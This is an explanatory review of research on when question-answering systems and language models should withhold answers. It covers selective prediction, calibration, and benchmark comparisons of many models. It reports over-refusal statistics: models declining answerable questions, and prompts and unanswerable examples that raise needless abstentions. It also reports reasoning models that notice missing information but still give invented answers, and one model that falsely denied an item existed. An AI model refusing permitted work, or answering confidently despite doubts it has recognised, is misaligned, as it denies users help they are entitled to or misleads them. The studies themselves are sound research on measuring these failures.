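In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) avoided the threshold problem by measuring AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random unanswerable question higher than a random answerable one (0.5 is chance). In six open-weight models, probes transferred between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.90. MuSiQue's questions need several facts, and the researchers made questions unanswerable by replacing a paragraph that contained one of those facts with a similar paragraph that did not.

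The signal therefore transfers between datasets whose passages lack the needed information, even when the questions come from very different sources. It transferred much less reliably between passages and mathematics problems with a missing quantity, where AUROC ranged from 0.17 to 0.94 depending on the model, the datasets and the direction of transfer.

Adjusting the threshold cannot change how a probe ranks questions. Zhang and colleagues trained some probes on unanswerable questions with their original passages and others on the same questions with the passages deleted, then calibrated both on identical examples. On SQuAD 2.0, AUROC was 0.947 with the passages and 0.923 without them for Qwen2.5, and 0.934 and 0.904 for Gemma 2. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a new threshold could not have closed these gaps. When used to decide which answers to withhold, the probes trained with passages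 raised F1 by 4.0 and 1.9 points, but they also let through more false answers.

A small additional classifier may reduce over-abstention without retraining the language model. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the score of each model's most likely answering word with that of its most likely abstaining word. They then trained a classifier on the few internal components that most affected this difference. Across ten models and three datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, the classifier chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own scores did, and it cut wrongful abstentions by a factor of 2.5. It also improved decisions on datasets not used to train it.

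## How can a system tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong?

A score that only measures whether the passage contains an answer does not show when the reader has chosen the wrong span, as FastQA did with the question about the Yuan dynasty. Selective prediction is meant to catch such errors. The reader always produces its best span, as it does under forced answering, and the system releases or withholds that span based on a separate confidence score.

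In the 1950s, Chi-Keung Chow studied how machines that recognise characters could reject doubtful inputs, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for doing so. Chow's solutions require full knowledge of the underlying probabilities, which nobody has for questions and passages. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) drops that requirement and gives general definitions that question-answering research has since adopted.

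### Coverage and risk

Suppose each answer has a confidence c, and the system releases the answer if c is at least the threshold t. Then

coverage = answers released / questions asked,

risk = wrong answers released / answers released.

The accuracy of the released answers is 1 − risk. Lowering t increases coverage and usually risk. Withholding a wrong answer to an answerable question lowers risk but does not improve the SQuAD 2.0 score.

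Under forced answering, coverage is 100% and the risk is the reader's ordinary error rate. El-Yaniv and Wiener also studied the opposite extreme, a system that never makes an error. Any system can achieve this by never answering, so they asked how many inputs a system could answer without making an error. They proved that for linear classifiers, a common family of models, the number can be zero if the data are unfavourable enough.

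Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied selective prediction to modern networks. Their method sorts labelled examples by softmax probability and searches for a threshold at which an upper bound on the risk stays below a chosen target. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while classifying almost 60% of the test images. (An error here means that the correct label was not among the network's five best guesses.)

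The bound on the error rate has to allow for luck in the sample. If a threshold chosen in advance releases n labelled answers and all of them are correct, the bound b satisfies (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With n = 100 and δ = 0.05, b is about 3%, so even 100 correct answers out of 100 aren't enough to guarantee an error rate of at most 1%. The guarantee also holds only if new inputs come from the same source as the labelled ones.

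### Ten answers sorted by confidence

The table shows ten invented answers from a reader that must always answer. Each row gives the result of releasing that answer and all the answers above it.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Wrong answers released | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Correct | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.94 | Correct | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.90 | Correct | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.86 | Wrong | 40% | 1 | 25% |
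| 0.81 | Correct | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.74 | Correct | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.66 | Wrong | 70% | 2 | 29% |
| 0.58 | Correct | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.45 | Wrong | 90% | 3 | 33% |
| 0.31 | Wrong | 100% | 4 | 40% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. The curve doesn't always rise, because releasing another correct answer can lower the risk. The coverage at 80% accuracy is the largest coverage at which at least 80% of the released answers are correct. Here it is 60%, with t = 0.74, even though accuracy dips to 75% at 40% coverage.

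The area under the curve summarises performance across all thresholds in one number, and lower is better. With N answers, coverage moves in steps of 1/N, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) explains, so the area is the average of the N risks. In the table, the area is 18.9%. Ordering the answers at random would give an average area of 40%, the reader's overall error rate.

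Errors near the top of the list count for much more than errors near the bottom. A wrong answer in position k increases the risk in every row from k down, by 1/k in its own row, 1/(k + 1) in the next, and so on. Its contribution to the area is therefore

(1/N) × (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/N).

The wrong answer in fourth place contributes 11.0 of the 18.9 points, and the one in last place contributes 1.0.

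A perfect score would put all six correct answers first and give an area of 11.3%, so the actual order adds 7.6 points. The area can't reach zero, because reordering doesn't correct the four wrong answers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the general limit. If a reader answers a share *a* of all questions correctly, the best possible accuracy is 100% up to a coverage of *a*, and *a*/coverage beyond that. The largest coverage at 80% accuracy is therefore *a*/0.8. With *a* = 0.6 this is 75%, but ten answers only allow steps of 10%, so the best achievable here is 70%.

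### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often answers are correct, so that 80% of answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The ten answers have an average confidence of 0.72, but only 60% are correct, so the score is overconfident. Halving every confidence would make the score badly underconfident, but it wouldn't change the order of the answers, so every risk in the table would stay the same. If all ten answers had a confidence of 0.6, the score would be perfectly calibrated on them but useless for deciding which to withhold.

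Recalibration therefore often does little for selective prediction. Rabanser and Papernot show that methods that only rescale a confidence score rarely improve its ranking of answers, and that a calibrator needs additional information about the input to do so. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), a calibrator trained on one set of questions and tested on another reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.9 percentage points. Its AUROC, here the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, rose by only 0.24 points.

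In *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026) found the same limit in four families of open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models' own token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.81, and rescaling the final confidence did not change this. The models answered from memory, without the passage, so the figures may not apply to models that read the passage.

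Calibration does affect the ranking when the error in a model's confidence scores varies by kind of question. If the scores are too high for one kind but not for another, wrong answers to the first will rank above correct answers to the second. Kamath and colleagues showed that this happens when a model receives a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions together

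Their reader was a BERT model trained on SQuAD 1.1, with no option to abstain. They tested it on 4,000 questions from SQuAD and 4,000 from a dataset not used to train it. This second dataset was NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA or Natural Questions, each in a version that contained only answerable questions.

A developer can't know in advance what users will ask but may have some examples of questions unlike those in SQuAD. To imitate this, the team gave some of the methods 2,000 questions from one of the five datasets and used a different one for the test. The results are averages over all 5 × 4 = 20 pairings.

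The simplest confidence score was the reader's highest softmax probability, which needs no further training. Another method, test-time dropout, ran the reader 30 times per question with random parts of the network switched off each time. The score was then either the average probability of the chosen span or how little that probability varied.

The remaining method was a calibrator, a separate model that predicts whether the reader's answer is correct. It was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and its seven features were the lengths of the passage and the answer and the reader's five highest span probabilities. The team trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 of the extra questions, and used another 400 of each to tune its settings. Another version used the same total number of examples, all from SQuAD.

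| Confidence score | Area under the curve (%) | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 20.5 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 19.3 | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and extra questions | 18.5 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Dropout, low variation | 28.1 | 24.5% | 15.4% |
| Dropout, average probability | 18.4 | 57.5% | 29.6% |
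| Calibrator with dropout features and extra questions | 17.3 | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Best possible | 9.6 | 74.9% | 66.6% |

At 80% accuracy, the calibrator released answers to 56.1% of the 8,000 questions, compared with 48.2% for raw probability, a difference of about 630 questions. When the reader answered every question, its accuracy was 81% on SQuAD, 39% on average on the unfamiliar datasets, and 59.9% on the mixture. The most it could answer at 80% accuracy was therefore 74.9% of the questions (59.9% divided by 0.8). The calibrator closed 29% of the gap between raw probability and that limit, and the version with dropout features closed 44%.

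The calibrator gained 5.4 of the 7.8 points when trained on SQuAD alone, so most of its advantage did not depend on the extra questions. Averaging over dropout runs did slightly better than the ordinary calibrator and needed no additional labelled data, but it took 30 times as much computation.

Variation between dropout runs was a poor measure of confidence. A span that gets a probability of 0.2 in every run doesn't vary, so this score would rank it as highly as a span that always gets 0.99. Geifman and El-Yaniv had used the same measure on ImageNet, where it also did much worse than raw probability. When the network answered on 60% of the images, its single best guess was wrong more than 20% of the time using dropout variation, compared with 10% using raw probability.

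Developers can also use the extra questions to train the reader itself. With raw probability as the score, this raised coverage at 80% accuracy to 51.8%, less than the calibrator achieved with the same data. But when the extra questions came from the same dataset as the unfamiliar test questions, retraining the reader worked better than the calibrator, giving an area of 16.4% compared with 17.9% (lower is better). A developer with labelled examples of the real questions should therefore probably use them to improve the reader.

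### Why raw probability fails on the mixture

When the highest softmax probability was 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions. A single probability threshold therefore either withholds these SQuAD answers, which are good enough to release, or releases the answers to unfamiliar questions, which are wrong more often than right.

The reader was underconfident on SQuAD and overconfident on the other datasets. It was underconfident on SQuAD because the training data gives one reference answer per question, while the test data gives several. When Kamath and colleagues allowed only one reference answer in the test, the probabilities on SQuAD were well calibrated, but those on the other datasets were still too high.

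The paper's breakdown of released answers shows that the calibrator's gain came from SQuAD questions. At 80% accuracy, raw probability released roughly 2,380 answers to SQuAD questions and 1,480 to unfamiliar ones, while the calibrator released about 3,030 and 1,450. With raw probability, the threshold needed to keep out errors on unfamiliar questions was so high that it also excluded hundreds of good SQuAD answers.

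When all the test questions came from SQuAD, or all from an unfamiliar dataset, the calibrator had almost no advantage over raw probability, which ranks answers reasonably well among questions of one kind.

A detector trained with the same features and data to identify and decline unfamiliar questions reached only 37.9% coverage at 80% accuracy, ten points below raw probability. Many answers to unfamiliar questions are correct, and such a detector withholds them along with the wrong ones.

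Part of the calibrator's success may come from the design of the test. Without passage length as a feature, its coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%, a drop equal to more than half of its lead over raw probability. Longer passages contain more candidate spans, so length is a legitimate clue to difficulty. But passage length also differs greatly between the datasets, so it can indicate which dataset a question came from. The gain might be smaller for a company whose familiar and unfamiliar documents are equally long.

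The gain also depended on how similar the extra questions were to the test questions. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets, helped each other. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA's two-paragraph questions.

These coverage figures use the best threshold for the test questions, which a deployed system can't know. A developer who wanted 80% accuracy and had only SQuAD questions to check would find that the reader reaches 81% when it answers every question. Answering every question in the mixture would give 60% accuracy.

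Some of the calibrator's apparent errors were reasonable judgments. In one pairing (NewsQA for the extra examples, TriviaQA for the test), the team read 100 answers scored as wrong in which the calibrator was most confident. In 62% of them, the reader gave a valid alternative or a span with slightly different boundaries from the reference. The team also read 100 answers scored as correct to which the calibrator gave very low confidence. In a quarter of those, the paragraph didn't contain enough evidence for the answer, so withholding it was reasonable even though the span matched the reference.

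### Can the same score detect unanswerable questions?

Kamath and colleagues' main experiments contained no questions labelled unanswerable, so they ran a separate test on 4,000 questions from the SQuAD 2.0 development set. They treated a question as unanswerable if the system's confidence in its answer fell below a threshold, and chose the threshold that gave the highest exact match. Exact match was 54.0 with the calibrator and 53.1 with raw probability, while always abstaining would score 48.9. The BERT reader with a null score that Tran and colleagues trained on SQuAD 2.0 averaged about 75 F1 over answerable and unanswerable questions. F1 is usually a few points higher than exact match, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

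Training on SQuAD 1.1 does little to make a model less confident on unanswerable questions that have a plausible wrong answer in the passage, because that answer can stand out from the other spans as clearly as a correct one would.

Training on unanswerable questions did not help with unfamiliar questions either. Replacing the reader with one trained on SQuAD 2.0 gave an area under the curve of 18.4% with the calibrator and 20.8% with raw probability, almost the same as before. A system that faces both kinds of question probably needs to combine separate information about each.

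*Sufficient Context* (2024) tested language models that answer from retrieved text, combining each model's own confidence rating with a judgement of whether the text was sufficient to answer the question. At a given coverage, the combination was at least as accurate as the rating alone, with the clearest gains on HotpotQA. For one model on MuSiQue, the fitted weight of the sufficiency judgement was zero.

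Unanswerable questions also lower the best result any confidence score can achieve, because every span returned for them is wrong. If half the questions are unanswerable and the reader is right on 80% of the rest, only 40% of its forced answers are correct. Even if the score ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, the system could answer at most 0.4/0.8 = 50% of the questions at 80% accuracy.

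### Have later methods beaten raw probability?

In *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) compared methods on 17 datasets, including some for tasks other than question answering, such as detecting duplicate questions. They concluded that no method consistently and considerably outperformed the highest softmax probability. The results for a BERT reader trained on SQuAD are somewhat better than that conclusion suggests.

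| Area under the risk–coverage curve (%) | SQuAD | Unfamiliar datasets | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 6.71 | 46.73 | 33.69 |
| Dropout, 30 runs | 6.00 | 44.35 | 33.05 |
| Random-forest calibrator | 6.15 | 45.93 | 33.27 |
| BERT calibrator that reads the full text | 14.72 | 60.31 | 47.87 |

Dropout and the random forest did slightly better than raw probability in every column. The paper's general finding that all methods do worse than raw probability on adversarial data comes from its other tasks and does not hold for this reader. Giving a calibrator more information did not necessarily improve it, since the one that took the whole passage and question as input did far worse than the random forest, which used only a few numerical features.

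These small gains are compatible with the larger ones Kamath and colleagues found. Varshney and colleagues trained their calibrators only on familiar data and tested them on familiar and unfamiliar questions separately. Raw probability does well in such tests because the questions are all of a single kind.

More recent results also vary with the task. In *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025), a T5 model, which generates its answers, learned to express its confidence after training on SQuAD. This confidence had an AUROC of 0.805, compared with 0.771 for the baseline. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) compares a trained score with raw probability on multiple-choice questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on CosmosQA, which has questions about short passages, the trained score reduced the area (lower is better) only from 3.9% to 3.6%. Raw probability left much more room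 for improvement for a smaller Llama model on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic subjects, and the area fell from 50.5% to 28.7%.

Asking a model to check its own answer can work well on one test and poorly on another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared self-checking with scores based on the likelihood of the words in each answer, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered 80% of the questions. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the error rate was 27.1% with self-checking and 36.9% with the average likelihood of the words. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the error rate was 39.5% with self-checking and 37.5% with the sum of the words' log-likelihoods.

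A more accurate estimate of answerability does not necessarily lead to clearly better answers for users. Zhang and colleagues tested an answerability probe on the full SQuAD 2.0 development set, using it to either keep each reply from Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 or replace it with an abstention. For Qwen, it was unclear whether this improved F1 over leaving the replies alone. For Gemma, it was unclear whether the probe did better than a score based on the probability of the prescribed no-answer reply. Yet on other SQuAD 2.0 questions, adding the probe to that probability had made the estimates of answerability more accurate for both models.

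A second model is another possible source of confidence. Kotte (2026), in *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong*, studied span taggers, which mark items such as names in a sentence. The system used another model's probabilities to rank the main tagger's output by risk, without changing that output. Kotte measured the reduction in excess area, which is how far the area under the risk–coverage curve exceeds the best possible area. For taggers built on language models, the best signal from inside the tagger's own network reduced it by 8.0%, a separately trained copy by 13.4%, and a different type of model by 16.3%.

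Choosing the second model that was most often right where the main tagger was wrong achieved 82% of the best available gain, compared with about 69% for choosing by overall F1, which was no better than choosing at random. The first method might also work for extractive readers, because they also produce spans, but these experiments did not include question answering.

### Keeping the best span and the option to withhold it

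A separate confidence score keeps an advantage of forced answering, which is that the reader model only has to find the best span and always returns it. The system can still withhold that span, and a developer can adjust how readily it does so without retraining the reader model. The right setting depends on how serious the errors would be.

The order of the two steps matters because, as Zhang and colleagues point out about their own method, a score that can only keep or remove an answer cannot recover one that the model never gave. If a v2 reader abstains before the confidence score is applied, a correct answer that it ranked second to "no answer" is lost. A developer can avoid this by forcing the v2 reader to return its best span and passing the difference between the span score and the null score to the calibrator as an extra feature. The calibrator would then have evidence about both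 the passage and the reader's likely errors.

A model's confidence scores can improve even when its accuracy barely changes. Chen (2026), in *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference*, trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about sound recordings, using a method that learns a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. Averaging over eight samples from that range raised accuracy only slightly, from 80.5% to 81.0%, but the share of questions the model could answer with an error rate of at most 5% rose from 41.8% to 58.4%.

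A confidence score has to cover every part of the system that can fail. In a search system, the reader may choose the best span from a passage that the search component should not have returned. *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale* (2022) found that calibrating only the reader left the whole system poorly calibrated, and that calibrating both components together worked better. A calibrator may also have to work on questions unlike its training data. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a calibrator trained on TriviaQA was applied to answers to Natural Questions without refitting.

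## How well do large language models decide whether a passage holds an answer?

A large language model can act as an extractive reader if its prompt tells it to copy the answer from the passage or mark the question unanswerable. The best models do this well on SQuAD 2.0, but crowdworkers wrote that dataset's unanswerable questions while looking at the passage. Sinha and McDonald used a more natural test, RadQA, in which physicians wrote questions about radiology reports. The physicians had seen the referral that requested the scan but not the report, so some questions have no answer because the radiologist didn't mention the matter.

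The test has 614 questions about 104 reports, and 154 of the questions are unanswerable. Thirteen models had to return the shortest exact span that answered each question or mark it unanswerable. These results are from prompts without examples.

| Model | F1 | False-answer rate | Over-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.8 | 12.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 15.6% | 8.3% |
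| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7 | 11.7% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.4 | 16.2% | 5.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71.0 | 22.7% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.1 | 16.9% | 9.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.1 | 15.6% | 13.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68.6 | 16.9% | 13.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 68.1 | 13.0% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 67.6 | 26.0% | 13.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 67.2 | 26.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 66.9 | 16.2% | 14.1% |
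| Ministral 3 14B | 58.8 | 18.2% | 20.2% |

Among the eleven models with F1 scores between 66.9 and 73.8, false-answer rates range from 11.7% to 26.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick are only 0.7 points apart on F1, but Claude gave 18 false answers to Maverick's 35 and declined 59 answerable questions to Maverick's 28.

How readily each model answers explains only some of the variation. Gemini 3 Flash answered unanswerable questions less often than DeepSeek V3.2 and also declined answerable ones less often, so it was better at telling the two apart.

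Small differences in the false-answer column mean little, because the 154 unanswerable questions come from only 57 reports. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5's false-answer rate runs from 6.2% to 18.2%. Only Maverick, DeepSeek and Scout had clearly higher rates than Claude.

Models with higher F1 tended to give fewer false answers (a correlation of −0.59), but F1 also rewards correct abstentions. When Sinha and McDonald used F1 on answerable questions alone, the correlation shrank to −0.28, which could easily be chance. In the 52 reports that had both answerable and unanswerable questions, they found that how well a model extracted answers from a report did not predict whether it would give false answers about it. The test could have missed a modest link, since each report had only about four answerable questions.

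### Fine-tuned readers and human annotators

The best published reader for RadQA, RadQA-DPO, has 3 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on the dataset's training questions. It scored 77.5 F1 and 55.2 exact match, compared with 74.8 and 48.2 for Gemini 3 Flash. An older BERT reader, also fine-tuned on RadQA, scored only 63.6 F1, but its exact match of 49.4 was higher than that of any of the 13 language models.

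Across all language models and questions, 35.4% of responses overlapped substantially with the reference answer (an F1 of at least 50%) without matching it exactly. In only 1.9% of responses, a model answered an answerable question with little or no overlap with the reference. When an answer didn't match exactly, the model had usually found the right part of the report but started or ended the span in a different place from the annotators. In another 13.1% of responses, the models made the wrong decision about whether to answer, and two-thirds of these errors were abstentions on answerable questions.

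The two human annotators averaged 84.5 F1. On the 280 questions that both answered, they scored 93.5 F1 against each other, while the models averaged 75.6 against a single annotator. The published results for the fine-tuned readers include only F1 and exact match, which don't show whether those readers give more or fewer false answers than the language models.

### Splitting a change in F1

If a new prompt raises a model's F1, the model may be choosing better spans or making better decisions about when to answer. The HasAns score depends on both, so it cannot separate them.

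Sinha and McDonald's method compares the score of each question before and after the change. Let d_q be the change in the score of question q, n the number of questions, and E the set of answerable questions that the model answered both times. Then

change in F1 = (1/n) Σ d_q for q in E + (1/n) Σ d_q for q not in E.

The first sum measures extraction, since the model answered all of those questions both times and only its spans could have changed. The second measures the decision to answer or abstain. It includes questions that the model stopped answering, questions that it started answering, and unanswerable questions on which its decision changed.

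Here is an invented example with four questions.

| Question | Before | After | Change | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Answered, 0.6 | Answered, 0.8 | +0.2 | Extraction |
| Answerable | Answered, 1.0 | Answered, 1.0 | 0 | Extraction |
| Answerable | Answered, 0.9 | Declined, 0 | −0.9 | Decision |
| Unanswerable | False answer, 0 | Declined, 1 | +1.0 | Decision |

The average score rises from 0.625 to 0.7. Better spans contribute 0.05 of the increase, and the changed decisions contribute 0.025. The second figure is small because it combines two large changes that nearly cancel out, so the method works best when used with the two error rates.

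The result can also depend on how the evaluation scores spans. Adding two answerable examples to the prompt raised average F1 by 1.4 points, and 64% of that gain came from changed decisions about whether the passage held an answer. Sinha and McDonald repeated the calculation with RadGraph F1, which compares the medical findings in two spans instead of their words. By that measure, 73% of the gain came from extraction.

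### One unanswerable example in the prompt

The next prompt added a third example, which was unanswerable. Its question was about gallbladder stones, and its report described a stone in the bile duct of a patient whose gallbladder had been removed. The example came with an explanation that the report did not mention the information.

| Average of 13 models | No examples | Two answerable examples | Unanswerable example added |
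|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 69.2 | 70.6 | 69.3 |
| False-answer rate | 17.5% | 17.1% | 14.3% |
| Over-abstention rate | 11.7% | 10.5% | 14.2% |

Adding the third example lowered F1 by 1.26 points. Changes in whether the models answered lowered it by 1.27 points, while changes in the spans they chose raised it by only 0.01. The split was nearly the same for RadGraph F1.

Across all 13 models, the example led to 272 new abstentions on answerable questions. Three-quarters of the withdrawn answers had an F1 of at least 50%. Their average F1 was 70.1, compared with 74.5 for the answers the models kept, and the difference could be chance. The example seems to have made the models more reluctant to answer in general, whereas a useful confidence score would have removed the weak answers first.

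The models also stopped giving 73 false answers and gave 18 new ones, a net reduction of 55. The figure of 272 does not subtract the questions that the models had previously declined but now answered. The over-abstention rates imply a net increase of about 222 abstentions on answerable questions, or roughly four for each false answer avoided.

Llama 4 Scout accounted for 34 of the 55 fewer false answers. Its false-answer rate rose from 26.0% to 34.4% with the two answerable examples, then fell to 12.3% with the unanswerable one. The other twelve models together gave 21 fewer false answers but declined about 159 more answerable questions. False answers became less common in seven of the 13 models, while over-abstention rose in twelve.

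A different unanswerable example might work better. Sinha and McDonald tried only one, a near miss whose explanation did not include what made it a near miss. This example was also always third, so some of the effect could have come from having three examples instead of two.

Changing how a model extracts spans can also leave its decisions about answerability nearly unchanged. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that restricts a language model to words that occur in the text. Given several retrieved passages, Llama 3.1 was right 83.2% of the time about whether a question was answerable, both with and without the restriction.

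### Letting other models vote

Sinha and McDonald also tried a consensus gate, which can change a model's decision to answer but not the span it extracts. The gate keeps a model's answer only if at least t of the other 12 models also answer the question, even if their answers differ. Otherwise, it replaces the answer with an abstention. The gate therefore removes false answers to questions that few of the other models answer, but not to questions that most of them answer.

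To choose t, the researchers split the reports randomly into halves, found the value that gave each model the highest F1 on one half, and measured the effect on the other. They repeated this 200 times. Without examples in the prompt, the gate lowered the average false-answer rate by 4.0 percentage points and raised over-abstention by 1.0 point. F1 rose by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from no change.

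The models with the most false answers benefited most. DeepSeek's false-answer rate fell by 14.4 points and Scout's by 9.9. Using only one other model as a check lowered the false-answer rate by 4.9 points in the median pairing, but also reduced F1 by 1.3 points.

The gate reduced false answers about as much as the unanswerable example did, while withholding fewer answers. Compared with the prompt with two answerable examples, the gate's results correspond to about five fewer false answers per model and four more abstentions on answerable questions. Adding the unanswerable example gave about four fewer false answers and 17 more abstentions. The models' mistakes evidently differed enough that their votes provided information that a general reluctance to answer does not.

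But the gate requires 13 model calls for each question, and Sinha and McDonald don't present it as ready for use. A hospital would need separate labelled questions, preferably from its own reports, to choose t. The study used reports from one institution. No radiologist checked the disputed answers, so some of the "false" answers may be supported by the report, and the study doesn't show how many of the rest would have misled a clinician.

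### Passages with deliberate flaws

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, created unanswerable questions by altering answerable ones. They took 100 items from Natural Questions that all the leading models in their study could answer and had language models change the question or the passage, for example by removing a necessary fact, adding a contradiction or making a name ambiguous. Some changes were slight enough that a model should still answer. One person checked 180 of the altered items and approved 93.1% of them.

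Models had to refuse and also give the right reason for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4 performed best, doing both on 73.0% of the questions it should have refused. In a second test, with several documents per question, DeepSeek-R1 performed best at 47.4%, while Claude scored 36.1%.

These scores understate how often the models abstained, because a refusal for the wrong reason counts as a failure. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the single-passage questions that it should have refused, but it named the right reason in 54.1% of cases. It also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. Those questions had slight flaws, so this is not the rate to expect on ordinary text. Models that answered fewer of the questions they should have refused tended to refuse more answerable ones (a correlation of −0.78).

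The prompt may be partly responsible for the excessive refusals. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tried the RefusalBench prompt on their own questions. The prompt tells models to use only the supplied text, and it made them decline many questions that were answerable.

Claude Sonnet 4 was also cautious in *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test in Japanese and English. It was good at abstaining when the documents lacked evidence or contradicted each other, but it declined 25.9% of answerable questions, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its rates in the two languages were 14.8% and 37.0%. The sample was probably small, since the reported rates fit about 54 questions per language. But Claude models vary in how cautious they are. In the radiology test, the newer Claude Opus 5 declined a smaller share of answerable questions than any other model.

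### Passages found by search

DeclineCraft tests whether models say that they lack an answer when a search system supplies the passages. Thakur and colleagues used the March 31, 2025 version of pages from a wiki about the video game *Minecraft*. They wrote 700 questions that these pages answer and 300 about features that the wiki documented only later. The models could use their own knowledge as well as the retrieved text, so a question counts as unanswerable only if both lack the answer. To check whether the models already knew the answers to the 300 questions, the team asked them without any passages.

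The study tested 27 models, some with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 40 configurations. Supplying five passages that did not contain the answer made the models abstain significantly more often in 38 of the 40. Related text without the answer apparently helps a model detect that it lacks the answer too.

When models could request up to two more rounds of passages, they correctly abstained significantly less often in 30 of the 40 configurations, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed (68.5% before and 69.3% after). Retrieving ten passages instead of five also reduced correct abstentions. Splitting a long document into windows similarly biases an extractive reader towards answering.

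Some models answered that the subject of the question did not exist. One question was how much protection copper horse armor gives, and the retrieved pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armor was not a recognised item and would therefore give 0 points, but the item is real and gives 4. Thakur and colleagues count such a denial as an error even if it is true, because an item's absence from the passages is not evidence that it doesn't exist.

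*Sufficient Context* examines whether the retrieved documents are enough to infer the known answer to a question. It then compares each response with that answer and labels it correct, an abstention or a hallucination. A model that answers correctly from memory therefore gets credit even when the documents are insufficient, although the same response would count as a false answer on SQuAD 2.0.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

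Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. Several studies have found that this makes them abstain less often, although one might expect it to help them notice missing information.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. Abstention on unanswerable questions was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models from which they were trained. Allowing one of the reasoning models to reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable mathematics and science questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

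The models' reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. These doubts do not prove that a model had recognised that a question was unanswerable, because some reasoning models routinely question their own work. When the researchers counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, the models also appeared to abstain on more answerable questions.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five reasoning models on flawed mathematics problems. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but they did so only 17% to 54% of the time. Otherwise, they either invented the missing information or kept reasoning until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens. When the researchers interrupted the models during these failures and asked for an immediate answer, the models could abstain correctly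 in more than half of the cases that would have run to the limit, and they could often explain what was wrong with the problem.

Two more studies found that small models detected missing information but did not act on it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, but continued anyway. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) found that when Qwen3-4B explicitly stated that a premise was missing, it still gave an answer more than 40% of the time.

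A two-sentence instruction to answer if possible and otherwise abstain raised Qwen3-4B's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 47.0% to 74.8%, and the model wrongly abstained on only 0.6% of answerable ones. Li and Gu then trained the model briefly on a single problem about the cost of a phone call, with the initial rate left out. Without the instruction, the trained model abstained on 86.1% of unanswerable questions and wrongly on 3.2% of answerable ones. This trade-off is much better than the one the unanswerable example produced with radiology reports, possibly because a missing number in a calculation is easier to identify than a missing statement in a report.

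Reasoning does not always reduce abstention. *TRIAGE* (2026) asked models to plan how to divide a limited token budget among a set of questions, some of them unanswerable. On science questions, ten models left an average of 26% of the unanswerable items out of their plans without extended reasoning and 47% with it, although they only had to plan, not answer.

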